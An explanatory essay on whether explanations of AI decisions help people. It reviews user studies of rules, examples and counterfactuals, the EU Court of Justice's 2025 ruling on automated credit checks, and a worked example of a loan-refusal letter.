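A circuit with 12 nodes may be readable to the researcher who found it, but an applicant who was refused a loan would probably learn little from it. An explanation can describe a computation correctly and still not help the person who receives it, so someone has to test it on people.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which seem coherent and understandable to readers, and useful ones, which help readers reach a goal such as making better decisions. The *Frogger* remarks were plausible but not faithful. Fewer than 1% of papers on explainability include a human study, so the evidence on usefulness comes from a fairly small number of experiments.

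### Designing the test

Suppose a lender's staff use an AI that recommends approving or refusing each loan, and the lender wants to know whether adding rules to the recommendations would help. It could ask the staff whether they like the rules, but people can like an explanation that misleads them. A better test has a task with right answers, a comparison group that sees the recommendations without the rules, and enough cases where the AI is wrong. Here are some invented results:

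| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept the recommendation when it is right | 70% | 85% |
| Staff accept the recommendation when it is wrong | 50% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 66% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 60% | 60% |

The rules made the staff more willing to accept any recommendation. The gap between the first two rows is 20 points in both columns, so the staff got no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If the AI is usually right, their score rises by nine percentage points, but they would score even higher (80%) by accepting everything without reading the rules.

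Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do next. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes a model that answers that dolphins swim and gives the reason "all aquatic animals swim". Someone who reads this will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

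### Do rules help people predict a system?

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations of insulin advice. People without diabetes imagined that they had it, and a fictitious system advised them to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. One group saw rules, for example that the system advises a lower dose when the temperature is below 10 degrees and would advise a normal dose above 30. A second group saw two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice, and a third saw no explanation.

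In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and picked which of three factors had determined it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the factor (P < 0.001) but not significantly better at predicting the advice (P = 0.264). Picking the factor only requires knowing the cue, so people seem to have learned cues from the rules.

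People who had seen rules also rated their own understanding higher than those who had seen no explanation (P = 0.001), so the rules would have seemed successful if the study had only asked people whether they understood the system. Across all participants, however, these ratings had practically no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in prediction. The task was also fairly intuitive, since people without explanations picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time. Several participants wanted to know why a rule held, which Clancey complained that MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out.

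Rules did help with prediction in a larger study, *Rules or Weights?* by Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026). They trained one small neural network to rate wines and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each of the 340 participants learned about one of the networks from a decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two. The trees and weights were surrogates that matched the network in 90% of the cases shown.

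With the tree on the screen, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Both figures fell to 63.9% when the tree was hidden, apparently because people found the rules harder to remember than to read. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

Neither format was better overall. For mushrooms, people did better with visible rules than with visible weights (78.7% against 65.6%), probably because the network's behaviour was hard to express as a weighted sum and the tree was slightly smaller. For wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned from weights rather than rules (72.3% against 63.9%). Every participant had seen some explanation and got feedback after each prediction, so we can't tell from the study how much people would have learned from feedback alone.

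Participants then had to change one attribute, by as little as possible, so that the network's output would flip. This is close to what a refused applicant has to do. For wine, people succeeded 26.8% of the time with rules and 43.6% with weights. The rules group made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the thresholds in the tree. The tree only approximates the network, whose own thresholds may be elsewhere. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants, larger changes succeeded more often.

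### How complicated can a rule be?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied what makes rules hard to use. They wrote rules about the food and medicines that suit imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

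Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer, though the effect was statistically reliable in only one of the two settings. Each new concept added about six seconds. In a loan rule, a new concept might be "stretched", defined as having a burden above 63 or at least two late payments. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the whole condition wherever it was needed than when the rules defined a term once and reused it, as programmers often do. Repeating a condition in several lines had no significant effect.

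None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who struggled with the practice questions, so complicated rules may still be harmful. People also found it harder to work out whether a change in the input would affect the outcome than to apply the rules to a single case.

A short rule can be too general. One participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, complained that a rule for identifying a bird was "just too broad, it could apply to so many other birds". For systems that show the full rules, *EUCA* recommends highlighting the part that applies to the current case.

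### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested the explanations language models give for their own answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and had to guess its answer to a related one. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds fly. Participants were told to predict GPT-4's answer, not the correct one.

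People predicted GPT-4's behavior better with its explanations than without them, but the round with explanations came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models as readers. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, but a stronger model's by only about 15, because the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them.

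An explanation may even make a good reader less accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes, then had five other models use the explanations to predict what would change that behaviour. They helped weaker models but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Nobody has shown that human experts react the same way, but it would be unwise to test an explanation only on beginners and then give it to auditors.

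### Following wrong advice

In their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 other people advice that was right only two thirds of the time. Some of the system's thresholds were slightly wrong. For instance, the correct rule was to lower the dose for more than 17 minutes of planned exercise, but the system lowered it only above 20. An explanation could therefore report the system's rule accurately even though the rule was wrong for someone planning 18 minutes.

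Participants first practised with feedback, so they could learn where the system made mistakes. In 30 new situations, people who saw rules followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation (P = 0.049), and so did people who saw examples (P < 0.001). But neither group made significantly more correct decisions. There were only two options, so if someone follows four more pieces of advice and makes the same number of correct decisions, two of the four must have been wrong. The increase in following advice among people who saw rules is fragile, though, because it depends on leaving out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time.

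A much larger study had similar results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested more than 1,500 people, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing how confident the AI was.

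Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people approve or refuse eight loan applications. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were similar applications, inputs with their weights, rules made with Anchors, or counterfactuals, which show changes to the application that would have reversed the recommendation. The AI was wrong in three of the eight cases, although participants read that it was 83% accurate.

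No type of explanation passed the study's strict test for improving decisions. Of the people who saw the Anchors rules, 12 called them useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning. High confidence had a much clearer effect, multiplying the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4. Two of the three wrong recommendations came with high confidence.

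In a later exploratory analysis, people shown counterfactuals did make better decisions (P = 0.0015). The wording implies that wrong recommendations are the baseline in that analysis. If so, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, which more than doubles the odds, but by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals can confuse people when the AI is right, but 0.03 looks more like no effect. The result is encouraging if it holds up, because most explanations fail to help people reject wrong recommendations. Participants nevertheless found counterfactuals harder to understand than weighted inputs.

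People often can't check a language model's answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They showed 125 high school graduates eight answers each from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

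| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People rated the one-sided argument best at explaining how the AI had reached its answer, though a different model had written it afterwards. It also led people to accept the most wrong answers. Arguments on both sides, also written by a different model, led people to accept the fewest. So an explanation can help people judge an answer without describing how the system produced it.

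In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The advantage of two-sided arguments is uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

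### What the EU's highest court requires

Some people have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not it would improve anyone's decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved" or adequate reasons for withholding it. The court enforcing that decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

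The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the main points:

- The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result.
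- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.
- A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets across the board.

The data-protection site datenschutz-notizen points out that the information has to relate to the individual case, and that describing every step in the decision is not enough either.

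A justification that has no link to the computation is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied", even if it satisfies the customer. The explanation must also be intelligible, which rules out listing the roughly 29 million rules that would describe GPT-2 small's attention heads. The press release doesn't mention surrogates, but a lender that relies on one would have a stronger case if it could show that the surrogate's rule holds for the person who asked.

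The ruling interprets only the GDPR. The EU's AI Act, in Article 86, and American credit law deal with explanations separately.

### One refusal letter

Suppose a lender's neural network refuses an applicant with a revolving burden of 70 and an external risk estimate of 72. She owes $7,000 on a credit limit of $10,000. Suppose also that, for applicants like her, the network happens to behave like this simple formula, although nobody at the lender has worked it out:

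score = estimate − burden ÷ 2, with approval at 42 or more.

She scores 72 − 35 = 37, so the network refuses her. The lender could explain this in several ways.

A list of cues would show her burden and her estimate as the main factors. She could check both figures against her own records, and if she really owes only $4,000, she could have the mistake corrected. But the list wouldn't show the limit, so she couldn't object to it or work out how much debt to pay off.

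A surrogate might produce the rule "we refuse anyone with a burden above 63", which lets her do more. She can check that the rule covers her, ask why the limit is 63, and challenge the lender if it approved someone with a burden of 68. She can also pay off $700 to bring her burden down to 63, but her score would then be 72 − 31.5 = 40.5, and the network would refuse her again. The wine study suggests this could happen often.

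A counterfactual would be "we would have approved you with a burden of 60". The lender can confirm this by running the network once with the new figure, and the formula gives 72 − 30 = 42. From this, the applicant knows she needs to pay off $1,000. But an estimate of 77 with her present burden would also have been enough, and the lender chose which change to mention. If the network would also have approved her under a different name, the statement about her burden would still be true, and she would have no way of finding out about the name.

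| Explanation | What she can check | What she can contest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of cues | Whether the figures are right | Errors in her data | No threshold to aim for |
| Surrogate's rule | Whether the rule covers her | The limit, and exceptions to it | The network may not follow it |
| Counterfactual | Whether the change works, by reapplying | A second refusal after she makes the change | Silent about other reasons |

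The Explanation Scorecard puts counterfactuals at Level 6 and rules at Level 4, but neither can replace the other here. The person receiving the explanation can learn from a counterfactual what she could change to get a different decision, and from a rule what policy she could dispute.

The counterfactual can also stop being true. If her estimate drops to 70 while she is paying off the debt, she will score 70 − 30 = 40 and fail. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, recommend that explanations indicate their scope, and give the example of a loan decision where salary is the key factor only while other factors stay within a certain range. The lender could also give a range of values, such as any burden from 0 to 60, which *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) calls an interval counterfactual. A range is more useful than a single value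 but needs more checking, since under IBM's loan rules an applicant can pass with 22 satisfactory trades and fail with 23.

A better letter would combine these elements:

> Our automated system refused your application using the enclosed data from your credit file. The figures that mattered most were your revolving burden (70) and your external risk estimate (72). A lower burden or a higher estimate improves your chances, and one can make up for the other. We reran your application and found that, with your present estimate, the system would have approved you at any burden of 60 or below. If your estimate falls, you will need a lower burden. If you send us proof that any figure is wrong, we will decide again.

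To write the letter honestly, the lender has to run the network on many versions of the application, including ones that change the applicant's name and other details that shouldn't matter. Even then, the letter describes only how the network responds to changes, not how it computes the answer. A court would have to decide whether that counts as the procedure "actually applied".

The lender can test the letter before sending it. It could give the surrogate's rule to one group of people, the bare counterfactual to another and the full letter to a third, then ask each group whether the network would approve three new applications. One has a burden of 62 and an estimate of 72, another has 60 and 72, and the last has 60 and 70. The network would approve only the application with 60 and 72. People who rely on the surrogate's rule will expect it to approve all three. The full letter gives readers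 a way to judge the application with the lower estimate, which the bare counterfactual lacks. The lender should also include a case where the burden in the letter doesn't match the applicant's bank statement, to see whether people who get the more convincing letter are less likely to notice.
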